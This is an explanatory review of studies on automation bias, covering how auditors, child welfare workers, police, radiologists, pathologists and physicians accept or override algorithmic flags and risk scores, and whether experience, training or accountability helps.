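Because the specialist was always right, an exercise that made auditors more receptive could only improve their decisions. If the specialist were wrong, the same exercise might make them more likely to accept bad advice. Peecher and colleagues present the exercise as a complement to training in AI skills. This is sensible, because auditors can't tell from confidence in their own abilities whether a particular piece of advice is sound.

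### A sophisticated tool and a partner's wishes

Firms sometimes try to overcome staff resistance to software by telling them how advanced it is. Koreff and Perreault (2022), in *Is sophistication always better?*, found that this can have a harmful side effect. Their experiment is also relevant to whether reviewers fear the consequences of their decisions.

According to Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment*, 84 financial auditors assessed the value of a client's business unit. The valuation supported the client's goodwill, the asset a company records when it buys another business for more than the value of its identifiable parts. If the unit was worth less than management said, the client might have to write off some of that goodwill. The researchers had planted errors and inconsistencies in management's analysis that inflated the unit's value.

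The auditors learned that the partner in charge thought earlier audits had been either too sceptical or not sceptical enough. They also read that their analytics tool was either more or less sophisticated than others on the market. The auditors gave too much weight to evidence in management's favour when the partner wanted less scepticism and they believed the tool was sophisticated. The effect disappeared when they read that the same tool was less sophisticated, or when the partner wanted more scepticism.

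Koreff and Perreault attribute the effect to how auditors expected their supervisor to evaluate them. Auditors who wanted to please a lenient partner expected more credit for a convenient conclusion if an impressive tool had been available. This differs from the usual automation bias because the auditors were following the partner's preference, and the software only made that easier. Describing a tool as sophisticated may thus reduce the neglect of good evidence while encouraging auditors to defer to a partner's preference.

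### Fewer restatements at firms that use AI

Software looks more useful to auditors in records from real audits than in these experiments. Studies of these records usually measure audit quality by restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. A restatement suggests that the auditor missed an error.

Fedyk, Hodson and colleagues (2022), in *Is artificial intelligence improving the audit process?*, used more than 310,000 employee résumés from 36 large audit firms to estimate how much each firm had invested in AI. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of AI workers over three years was associated with a 5.0% reduction in the likelihood of a restatement. The association was larger in 2014–2017 than in 2010–2013. It was much weaker when the researchers measured hiring at individual offices, which they attribute to firms developing AI centrally.

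Law and Shen (2024), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Audit Firms?*, found more mixed results in local offices in the United States. They compared clients of offices that had hired an AI employee with clients of offices that had not, allowing for lasting differences between offices. Total restatements did not fall. Serious restatements, in which a company warns investors not to rely on its earlier accounts, fell by about 35% relative to their average rate, but this was significant only at the 10% level. The estimated fall in restatements involving an investigation by the financial regulator was 125% of their average rate, an impossible reduction that reflects how imprecise estimates for such rare events can be.

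The study's most informative result concerns going-concern opinions, in which an auditor warns that a company may not survive. Offices with AI staff issued fewer warnings about companies that did not go bankrupt within a year, and showed no sign of missing more bankruptcies. If they had simply been more reluctant to issue warnings, they should have missed more bankruptcies, so this looks more like better judgement. But missed bankruptcies are rare, so the study could easily have failed to detect a small increase.

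Both studies inferred the use of AI from hiring and did not observe auditors reviewing flags. Their data also end in 2019, before auditors had today's AI systems. Better audits could have come from more accurate software, from staff having more time for difficult questions, or from other changes at firms that were investing heavily. Average audit quality can improve even if auditors dismiss many correct flags. If software finds ten real errors that nobody would have found before and auditors pursue only four, the accounts still contain four fewer errors. The field evidence therefore supports continuing to use the software, though the experiments suggest that auditors could get more out of it.

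### Pursuing the right flags

Training auditors only to distrust automated output would make several of these problems worse. The auditors in the loan and discount-rate experiments already gave sound AI evidence too little weight in some conditions, and a course of stories about failed algorithms could give them another reason to side with management. Training them to pursue every flag would waste their time, and the habit would probably not last where supervisors penalise fruitless inquiries.

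The opening example, with 800 correct flags and 4,950 wrong ones, shows that pursuing more or fewer flags is different from getting better at choosing which ones to pursue.

| What the reviewer pursues | Correct flags pursued | Wrong flags pursued | Share of pursued flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of all flags, at random | 200 | about 1,238 | 14% |
| Three quarters of all flags, at random | 600 | about 3,713 | 14% |
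| Three quarters of the correct flags and a quarter of the wrong ones | 600 | about 1,238 | 33% |

A reviewer who becomes more suspicious or more trusting moves between the first two rows, and reaches the third only by getting better at telling correct flags from wrong ones. An experiment with only correct flags cannot distinguish the second row from the third, because the reviewer pursues 600 correct flags in both. A test of training therefore has to include both correct and wrong flags and report the follow-up rate for each.

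To question a flag, auditors need knowledge specific to that flag. In the sales experiment, customer numbers had fallen while sales rose. The fall might mean nothing if the company had changed its definition of a customer during the year. Otherwise, the company would have to explain how fewer customers had bought more.

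## Studies of officials who review risk scores

Public agencies often give their staff a risk score instead of a plain flag, so an official who sees 12 out of 20 must decide whether 12 is cause for concern. Findings on how officials use these scores can seem contradictory, partly because the researchers compared different things. Dutch civil servants mostly overrode a score, call workers in Pennsylvania often made good decisions despite faulty scores, and Spanish police officers reportedly kept about 95% of the scores they were given.

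### Advice from an algorithm or from consultants

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that tested whether people defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert. Participants acted as members of a school board that had hired three teachers for a trial period and could keep only two. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. All read that the score was 95% accurate. Some read that it came from a machine-learning algorithm, and others read that it came from consultants.

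The researchers made the score and the written evaluations conflict. The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, never had the worst written evaluation, so following the score meant dismissing someone the personnel officer had rated above a colleague. Few participants followed the score.

| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
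| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The difference is statistically significant only among the civil servants, who were less likely to follow advice when it came from an algorithm. The civil servants took the survey in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authorities had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk to select benefit applicants for manual checks, and had wrongly accused many families of fraud. Among the 498 civil servants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap was smaller (6.9% against 8.8%) and not significant. This suggests that the scandal had made those who did know more wary.

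Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that there was no general automation bias, but their experiments tested only its strong form, because the contrary evidence was on the same screen as the score and nobody had to look for it. The results therefore reveal little about a caseworker who never opens the file. The task also had no correct answer. If a score really is 95% accurate, overriding it because of a colleague's brief impression may be underreliance.

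### Selective adherence

The same researchers looked for a second bias, selective adherence, in which people follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the person concerned. In the second and third experiments, some participants saw the lowest score next to a typical Dutch surname and others saw it next to El Amrani, a common surname among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. The analysis included only participants of Dutch descent.

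Selective adherence appeared in the second experiment, where 12.3% of participants dismissed the Moroccan-Dutch teacher and 8.6% dismissed a Dutch teacher with the same score. The evidence is weak, since the difference is significant in the one-tailed test the researchers had planned (p = 0.042) but not in a two-tailed test. Among civil servants, the pattern reversed, with 5.0% dismissing the Moroccan-Dutch teacher and 8.3% the Dutch one.

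Most of the difference in the second experiment came from people who thought consultants had produced the score. In that group the figures were 12.9% and 6.2%, compared with 11.6% and 10.6% in the algorithm group. The experiment gives very little direct evidence that people follow algorithms selectively. It also doesn't show that an algorithm reduces the bias, because the contrast between the groups could be due to chance.

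Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. They accept that some may have wanted to appear unprejudiced because the survey panel had links to the government. If so, those civil servants might behave differently at work. An agency would not notice selective adherence in its overall acceptance rate, because reviewers who uphold too many flags against one group may dismiss too many against another.

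### Faulty scores at a child welfare hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, allowed researchers to study real decisions. Call workers at the county's child welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have had a score from 1 to 20 for the estimated risk that a child will be placed outside the home or reported again. If the estimate for placement alone reaches 18, the software marks an investigation as mandatory, but a worker can still decline it with a supervisor's approval.

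For a time, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the software calculated some scores from incomplete family histories. Most of the resulting errors were small. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with those workers had seen, using 11,802 reports over which workers had some discretion.

The workers used the tool. After its introduction, the overall rate of investigation stayed at about 45%, but the rate for cases that qualified for a mandatory investigation rose from 58% to 71%. But they did not follow it blindly. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. After investigation, social workers opened a case for more than half of those with underestimated scores and only 15% of the others,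 so many of the extra investigations seem to have been justified.

The workers may not have realised that any score was wrong. They could open the same records that the software had misread, and a family with a long history looks worrying in the file whatever its score. The good results may therefore have come more from access to the records than from skill in spotting bad scores.

Workers corrected far fewer errors when scores were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases that the software marked as mandatory, and 57% of those it marked as mandatory by mistake. Some of those families may have needed a visit anyway, so the 57% is not a rate of overreliance.

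In a later paper with the same main title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) reanalysed the county's data, allowing for the month, the call worker and the type of allegation. A mistaken mandatory mark roughly doubled the odds of an investigation, and the resulting investigations were less likely to lead to services or a reopened case. Neither estimate met the researchers' strict 1% threshold for significance. They describe the pattern as a slight automation bias, and it appeared where overriding the software required a supervisor's approval. They also warn that the fault did not affect cases at random. The software had little to miss when a family had few past records, so cases with wrong scores differed from the rest in other ways.

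De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers succeeded because they could hear the caller's account and consult the original records, had time to do both, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The data cannot show which of these reasons mattered.

### Explaining away a score

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) used transcripts of 41 team meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, to study how reviewers reasoned, which records of decisions don't show. The meetings covered 207 reports of maltreatment, and the county had chosen at random which teams could see a risk score. A team reviewed the family's history and the new report, discussed what to do, and only then opened the score. It spent about 12 minutes on each case.

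When the score matched their team's decision, caseworkers accepted it, and the researchers found no instance of anyone questioning it. Scores in the middle of the range frustrated caseworkers. One called such scores "useless", and another described a 12 as "a very neutral number".

This was partly a misreading of the scale. The screen also showed the estimated chance that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years, which was below 5% for scores under 9 and only 35% at the maximum score of 20. A team that saw little meaning in an 8 was therefore overlooking a fairly reassuring estimate. Caseworkers discussed only the score, never the percentage, and seem to have treated the middle of the scale as an even chance.

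When a score contradicted their decision, caseworkers usually looked for a fault in the tool. Some objections were sound. The model did not use the current allegation, so a family with no history could get a low score even if a child had just been injured. Others were guesses. For example, caseworkers expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, but the model did not use them. All the caseworkers had attended a three-hour training session on the tool, but some said they did not know which records it used, and some admitted they had not read the training materials.

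A score changed the decision in only two cases, when a 16 and a 20 each led a team to reconsider a report it had planned to close. A regression showed no association between scores and decisions, but the estimate is imprecise because there were so few cases. For a ten-point rise in the score, the 95% interval runs from a drop of more than half in the odds of an investigation to an increase of almost 80%.

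Eiermann and colleagues call this pattern rationalisation. The transcripts cannot show whether the teams or the scores were right, and a valid objection remains valid even if someone thinks of it only to defend a decision. More worryingly, the teams looked for faults in a score only when they disagreed with it, so they would miss an error that supported their first impression.

### Better decisions without following the score

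A tool can improve decisions even if its users seldom do what the score suggests. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar tool in another Colorado county, covering 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams could choose to look at the score after hearing the report read aloud and before deciding. Their notes record a score in 73% of the cases where one was available.

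Access to the score did not change the overall rate of investigation or lead to more investigations of children with high scores. Yet hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams had access. A combined index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment also improved, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046), though chance could explain this. The teams' notes suggest that the score saved them some of the work of assembling a family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed. Before the trial, the agency had used examples to teach the teams when not to decide a case by its score. One example was a child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which state law requires the agency to investigate.

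In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) studied a different trial, which covered 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who received a score alongside the usual records arranged more services and foster-care placements for the children at highest predicted risk, and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell.

Both trials measured the effect of giving staff a score, but neither tested how staff handled incorrect scores. They do show why how often officials follow a tool is a poor measure of its value. In the Colorado trial, a researcher who looked only at how often teams investigated high-scoring children would have concluded that the tool made no difference.

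### A wrong grade from a colleague or an AI

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 1,339 Greek teachers reviewed a student's exercise that had already received a wrong grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the grade, and others that an AI system had. The screen showed whether each of the five answers was correct, so teachers could work out the fair grade. The student deserved an 8 in the harsh version and a 2 in the lenient version.

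Teachers then gave their own grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair grade. Leaving the 5 unchanged would give a distance of 3.

| Error in the suggested grade | Average distance, colleague's grade | Average distance, AI's grade | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

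The paper's headline figure of 22% is the adjusted difference of 0.30 divided by 1.38. It means teachers ended up 22% further from the fair grade when the harsh suggestion came from an AI, not that 22% of them deferred to it. Without adjustment for teachers' characteristics, subjects and counties, the difference in averages is 0.20, or about 14%.

The AI label mattered less than the wrong grade itself. In the harsh version, both groups removed only about half of the three-point error, although they had all the information needed to remove it completely. Both groups left lenient errors uncorrected even more often. The label made no significant difference in the lenient version, but the interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one in the harsh version. A combined analysis did find that the label's effect differed between the two versions.

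The reason the label mattered is less clear. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers' belief that the AI was competent. But teachers rated the human grader as more able in both versions, and they did so after choosing a grade, so they may have given the ratings partly to justify that grade.

The harsh version more closely resembles a wrong fraud flag, because the error counts against the person under review. The Dutch experiments found no extra deference to an algorithm in a similar situation, possibly because of how they measured deference. Board members had to choose which teacher to dismiss, so a small influence would often leave their choice unchanged. Small influences are easier to detect in grades, which can move by a single point.

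### Spanish police and the 95% figure

Since 2007 Spanish police have used VioGén, software that estimates the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will suffer it again. The journalist Catanzaro describes how an officer asks the woman a series of questions and enters her answers. According to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), the software then assigns one of five risk levels, from negligible to extreme. In extreme cases police may provide 24-hour surveillance, while women at the lower levels mainly receive follow-up calls.

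The most serious danger here is an omission error, in which police give a woman too little protection because her score is low. By November 2024 the system had more than 100,000 active cases and rated about 85% of the women as facing little risk, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). Officers receive training in when to overrule the score. Yet Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit done without access to the system, reports that officers keep the score in 95% of cases and concludes that the decision is in effect left to an algorithm.

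A 95% acceptance rate does not by itself show that officers rely too much on the scores. Suppose officers assess 1,000 women and change 50 scores, which gives that rate. If 30 of the original scores were wrong, the officers may have corrected all of them and needlessly changed 20 others. If 150 were wrong, at least 100 wrong scores remained. The rate shows only that the officers corrected at most 50 errors.

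Later violence is an imperfect guide to how often the scores are wrong. Spain's Interior Ministry has reported that about 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those at low risk later reported further harm. Some harm is expected even when a low rating is correct, and police protection also affects what happens. To find overreliance, investigators would need to look for cases where the officer had clear evidence of danger and still kept a low score.

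The officer's own judgement can also affect the score. An officer who believes a woman is in danger may record a doubtful answer as a yes, which can raise the score before the officer decides whether to override it. Some of the 95% may therefore be officers agreeing with themselves. But a wrong score can influence several people. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* explains that police send the score to the prosecutors and judges who handle the case. Police also repeat the assessment periodically, which gives them a chance to correct an earlier mistake.

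### Why the findings differ

The reviewers in these studies also worked under very different conditions.

| Reviewers | Evidence besides the score | Time | Power to override | Knowledge of the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch citizens and civil servants | A colleague's evaluation on the same screen | Own pace | Full | Told it was 95% accurate |
| Allegheny call workers | The call and the original records | Enough to consult the records | Supervisor's approval needed for the highest placement scores | No reasons given for a score |
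| Douglas County teams | Family history and the new report | About 12 minutes a case | Full, subject to later review | Three hours of training, unevenly absorbed |
| Greek teachers | Every answer marked right or wrong | Own pace | Full | Told only that an AI had graded the work |
| Spanish police | An interview with the woman | Not reported | Full | Trained to overrule it |

The most plausible reason for the good results in Allegheny County is that reviewers had independent information from correct original records. Such records can't protect against errors when they are themselves wrong, as with the faulty travel records that led British officials to stop some families' child benefit. Good information is also not always enough. The Greek teachers had a complete answer key and still left about half of the harsh error in place.

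All five groups had formal authority to override the scores, so that authority alone cannot explain much of the difference between them. The effort required to override may matter more. Allegheny's call workers had the most trouble with wrong scores when they needed a supervisor's approval to override them, which fits the earlier evidence that people reject fewer suggestions when doing so takes extra work. But those cases also had the highest displayed scores, and a very high score may itself be persuasive.

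None of the studies varied the time available, so they cannot show how much a heavier caseload would change the results. They provide more evidence about how knowledge of the tool affects reviewers. The Douglas County teams made their best objections when they knew what the model left out, and their worst when they guessed what it included. The other Colorado county also taught its staff about the tool's limits, but its teams saw the score before they had made up their minds. That may have made it easier to use the score as a prompt for further questions. However, two counties with different staff and outcome measures are too few to establish this.

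## Whether experience and general training protect reviewers

Experience and some kinds of training help reviewers catch wrong flags, but neither has eliminated automation bias. Experienced reviewers know what an ordinary case looks like, and reviewers who have taken a course on AI know that software makes mistakes, so both should find wrong flags easier to catch. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. Later experiments mostly agree that experts remain susceptible, although experience does help. Some kinds of training have also made people accept fewer wrong outputs.

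Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can compare a doctor's answer with a known diagnosis. A radiologist who sees an AI's rating beside an image is in a similar position to a financial auditor who sees a risk score beside a payment. But the radiologist usually has the relevant evidence on the screen, while the auditor may have to ask the client for it.

### Radiologists at three levels of seniority

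In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

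| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists at all levels of experience were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of the images wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which is similar to an auditor upholding a false fraud flag.

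The experiment compared wrong suggestions with right ones, and no one read the images without a suggestion. The drop from about 80% to 20% therefore combines the harm from a wrong suggestion with the loss of help from a right one. Some images may have been hard enough that an inexperienced radiologist would have misread them without a suggestion.

A smaller experiment found more protection from experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that did not exist, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. Among moderately experienced readers it fell from 60% to 47%, and among very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. Each percentage comes from only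 30 readings, so the lack of change among very experienced readers may not hold in a larger sample.

Both experiments are more informative about commission errors than omission errors, where experience may protect people less. Mosier found in one of her later studies that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which the share of cancers that radiologists detected fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that there was no cancer. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked less at these images, which gave them less chance to use their skill.

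Reviewers can read a case correctly and still make the wrong decision. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested trainee radiologists with estimates that were sometimes wrong. When trainees rated a case correctly despite a wrong estimate, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the estimate 19.4% of the time. This looks like the strong form of automation bias. Similarly, a caseworker could find a claimant's documents in order and still refuse the claim because it was flagged.

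### How pathologists combine an AI's estimate with their own

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured whether 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience, accepted an AI's answers outright or moved partway towards them. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with estimates from a working AI system, which was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. For half of the images, a countdown limited them to ten seconds.

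To measure automation bias, the researchers converted each estimate to a yes or no answer, based on whether it reached the 25% of tumour cells needed for direct DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 assessments made with AI, experts switched from their first answer to the AI's opposite answer. The switch was right 29 times and wrong 38 times.

Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of 7%, which is 38 changes divided by all 560 assessments. The overreliance rate defined earlier would be higher, because its denominator includes only cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. Some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI, since experts who judge the same image twice can disagree with themselves, and no group repeated the task without AI.

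To measure anchoring, the researchers fitted the experts' final estimates to a weighted sum, where *c* is a constant:

$$\text{final estimate} \approx c + 0.55 \times \text{own first estimate} + 0.44 \times \text{AI's estimate}$$

Suppose an expert first estimates 20% and the AI then suggests 40%. If we ignore the constant, the expert's final estimate is about 29%, which crosses the 25% line. Anchoring can therefore lead to the same wrong decision as fully accepting the AI's figure, and a reviewer who moves only partway may still feel independent.

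Moving partway toward the AI's estimate is often sensible, since averaging two independent estimates tends to cancel some of their errors. With AI, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it, though practice may have helped because the AI round always came second. Average error can fall even when bad switches outnumber good ones, because it reflects every change in the estimates, while switches include only changes that crossed 25%. Anchoring does harm when people give poor advice too much weight. The experts gave less weight to the AI's less accurate estimates but did not manage to disregard them.

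The experts made 19 harmful switches with the countdown and 19 without it. But their average error in those cases was larger with the countdown, at 27.8 points compared with 19.4, and they generally moved further towards the AI's estimate.

More experienced experts relied less on the AI. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (adopting it completely), reliance fell by 0.06 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.09) with each step up through four bands of experience. This measure doesn't distinguish following good advice from following bad advice, so lower reliance could mean better judgement or stubbornness. In the experiments by Peecher and colleagues, for example, experienced auditors relied less on sound advice because it came from AI. The mammography results are better evidence that experience helps, because the senior radiologists did better when the AI's suggestions were wrong and no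 worse when they were right.

### Twenty hours of AI literacy

General AI courses are an obvious remedy for overreliance, since an agency can teach the same one to all its staff. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, run from June to August 2025. All of them had completed such a course, with 20 hours of training on what large language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

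Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult conventional sources as well as recommendations from ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive unaltered recommendations, while the other 22 received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

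According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians gave three possible diagnoses for each case with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Three other physicians marked the answers without knowing who had received the flawed advice.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
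|---|---|---|---|
| Overall diagnostic score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Most likely diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These scores cover all six cases, but only three of them contained errors. If the errors did not affect the physicians' work on the other three, the gap in overall scores on the flawed cases was about 28 points.

Some of this gap may have come from a lack of good advice. A physician who noticed an error and ignored the recommendation still had to solve the case without the help the other group received. A third group with no AI would have made it possible to separate the effect of missing good advice from the harm done by accepting errors. Qazi and colleagues attribute the gap to automation bias, which probably explains a good part of it, and their result strongly suggests that physicians remain susceptible after 20 hours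 of training.

The trial does not measure the training's effect, because every physician had taken it. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points or twice as many. To find out, researchers would have to assign only some physicians to the course, then give both groups the same mixture of sound and flawed advice. All 60 physicians in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* had also received AI training, as had the 72 in the same team's later trial of warning signals, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

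In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave second-year medical students a lecture on the abilities and limits of AI, followed by a practice case. The students ranked possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Of 185 students, 65 became more accurate and 26 became less accurate. Students who had done badly at first gained the most, though they also had the most room to improve.

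The students also rated how much the AI had influenced them. Those it had helped and those it had harmed both gave higher ratings than students whose accuracy had not changed. They could apparently tell that the AI had affected their answers, but not whether it had improved them. The exercise had no group without the lecture, so the lecture may have prevented other mistakes or had no effect.

### Warnings, lessons and practice with failures

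Simulator experiments can separate the effects of different kinds of training, although their participants are usually students. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a flight task in which students kept a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. An automated monitor announced events and told them how to respond. The students knew that the monitor could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

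General scepticism gave the students little protection. In a first experiment with 80 students, those who had the monitor followed an average of 3.9 of its six wrong directives, even though they underestimated its reliability. On average they thought about 82% of its directives were correct, when the true figure was 94%. They also missed 2.4 of six events that the monitor failed to announce, compared with 0.2 among students without it. Students who thought the monitor failed more often made fewer errors, but doubt alone was not enough to make the group check its instruments.

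In a second experiment with 144 students, some working alone and others in pairs, Skitka compared three kinds of training:

- Students who learned that they *could* check the monitor against the gauges and map followed 3.84 of six wrong directives on average.
- Students who learned that they *must* check every directive followed 3.31. The difference from the first group was not statistically significant.
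- A third group also had to check every directive, but learned in addition about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. They followed 2.59, significantly fewer than either of the other groups.

After the lesson about errors, students followed about a third fewer wrong directives, but they still followed 43% of them, and the lesson did not reduce omission errors. Neither a second crew member nor the word "Verify" on the screen significantly affected either kind of error. An agency should therefore expect little from simply adding "check all flags carefully" to its manual.

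People may learn more from a failure they experience than from one they hear about. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008) with 24 engineering students, later excluding one. The students supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system with an aid that announced faults and diagnosed their causes. All learned that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half, the aid also failed to announce two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenter told them afterwards how well they had detected the faults.

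Practice greatly reduced omission errors at first. When the aid first missed a fault in the main test, 80% of the students who had only received the warning missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had practised with such failures. At the next fault the aid missed, the rates were 22% and 18%. Experiencing one real failure seems to have helped the first group more than the warning had.

But practice with missed faults did not help students recognise a wrong diagnosis. At the end of the test, 74% of all students followed one, with almost equal numbers from each group. Conversely, in an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, students who met wrong diagnoses in training later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely when the aid reported no fault. A benefit agency that trained its caseworkers only on false flags could therefore leave them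 just as likely to overlook problems in cases the software had not flagged.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), used the same kind of simulation with 88 students. They warned all the students that the aid was imperfect and told them always to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the start of their work. When it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, 4.5% of this half followed it, compared with 20.4% of the students for whom it was the first failure. The earlier failure happened during the work, but trainers could stage one in a course.

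Students had received either five or twenty correct diagnoses before the final failure, and the number made no significant difference. Like the emissions experiment, this result gives little support to the idea that a longer run of correct output makes people more likely to accept the next error. But the session lasted at most two hours, while a caseworker may go months without discovering a wrong flag.

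Of the eleven students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened all the information needed to reject it. Four of them seem to have looked at this information without taking it in. An agency that monitors reviewers by recording which documents they open would count these students' checks as complete.

A warning can also increase checking without improving decisions. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, asked 93 people, mostly students, to choose the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs with the help of an AI dashboard. In each task, the dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one. One group read that similar systems had made errors and that participants had to verify the ratings before deciding. In the first task, these participants opened about 15 pages of detailed information, compared with 8 in a control group. In the second, they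 spent longer on the applicants' interview transcripts.

They did not choose significantly better applicants in either task, but they rated their own decisions more highly than the control group rated theirs. The task may have been too easy to show an improvement, since every group averaged more than four correct choices out of five. Across all participants, people who checked more also chose better. This may be because careful people do both, in which case making everyone open more pages would not have the same benefit.

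### Responsibility for the decision

The Radiological Society of North America reported that Dratsch suggested several remedies after his experiment, including teaching users how a system reasons and making sure they feel accountable for their own decisions. Evidence on whether accountability helps is mixed.

In 2000, Skitka and colleagues published a flight simulation experiment with students. According to Kupfer and colleagues' summary, the students made fewer automation-related errors when the experimenters held them responsible for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. But when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on professional airline pilots, it made no significant difference to their performance.

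*Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports that students and commercial pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to verify it and made fewer errors. The researchers could not assign that feeling at random, so conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. Professional pilots may already feel so responsible for safety that an experimenter's instruction adds little.

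Kupfer and colleagues gave a third group in their experiment something closer to a legal notice. Participants read that European data protection law obliged them to verify the dashboard's ratings, that they were responsible for the selection and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. They reported feeling more responsible than the other groups did, but they did not check more or choose better applicants than the control group. One explanation the researchers offer is that people perform better when they are responsible for how they reach a decision, but not when they are responsible only for its outcome.

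If this is right, a manager should ask a caseworker which evidence they checked and why it supported the decision. Warning caseworkers that they will take the blame for mistakes could make them more afraid to override a flag.

### What happens to correct advice

These experiments compare different things, so their effects do not all measure the value of training.

| Study | Participants | Training or instruction | Comparison | Effect |
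|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues | 44 physicians | 20-hour AI course for everyone | Flawed with unaltered advice | Scores 14.0 points lower with flawed advice |
| Hayden and colleagues | 185 medical students | Lecture on AI for everyone | Answers before and after using AI | 65 improved, 26 got worse |
| Skitka | 144 students | Lesson on omission and commission errors | Usual training | Wrong directives followed fell from 3.84 to 2.59 of 6; omissions unchanged |
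| Bahner and colleagues | 23 engineering students | Practice with missed faults | Warning only | 18% instead of 80% missed the first unannounced fault; commission errors unchanged |
| Reichenbach and colleagues | 88 engineering students | Wrong diagnosis early in the work | Warning only | 4.5% instead of 20.4% followed a later wrong diagnosis |
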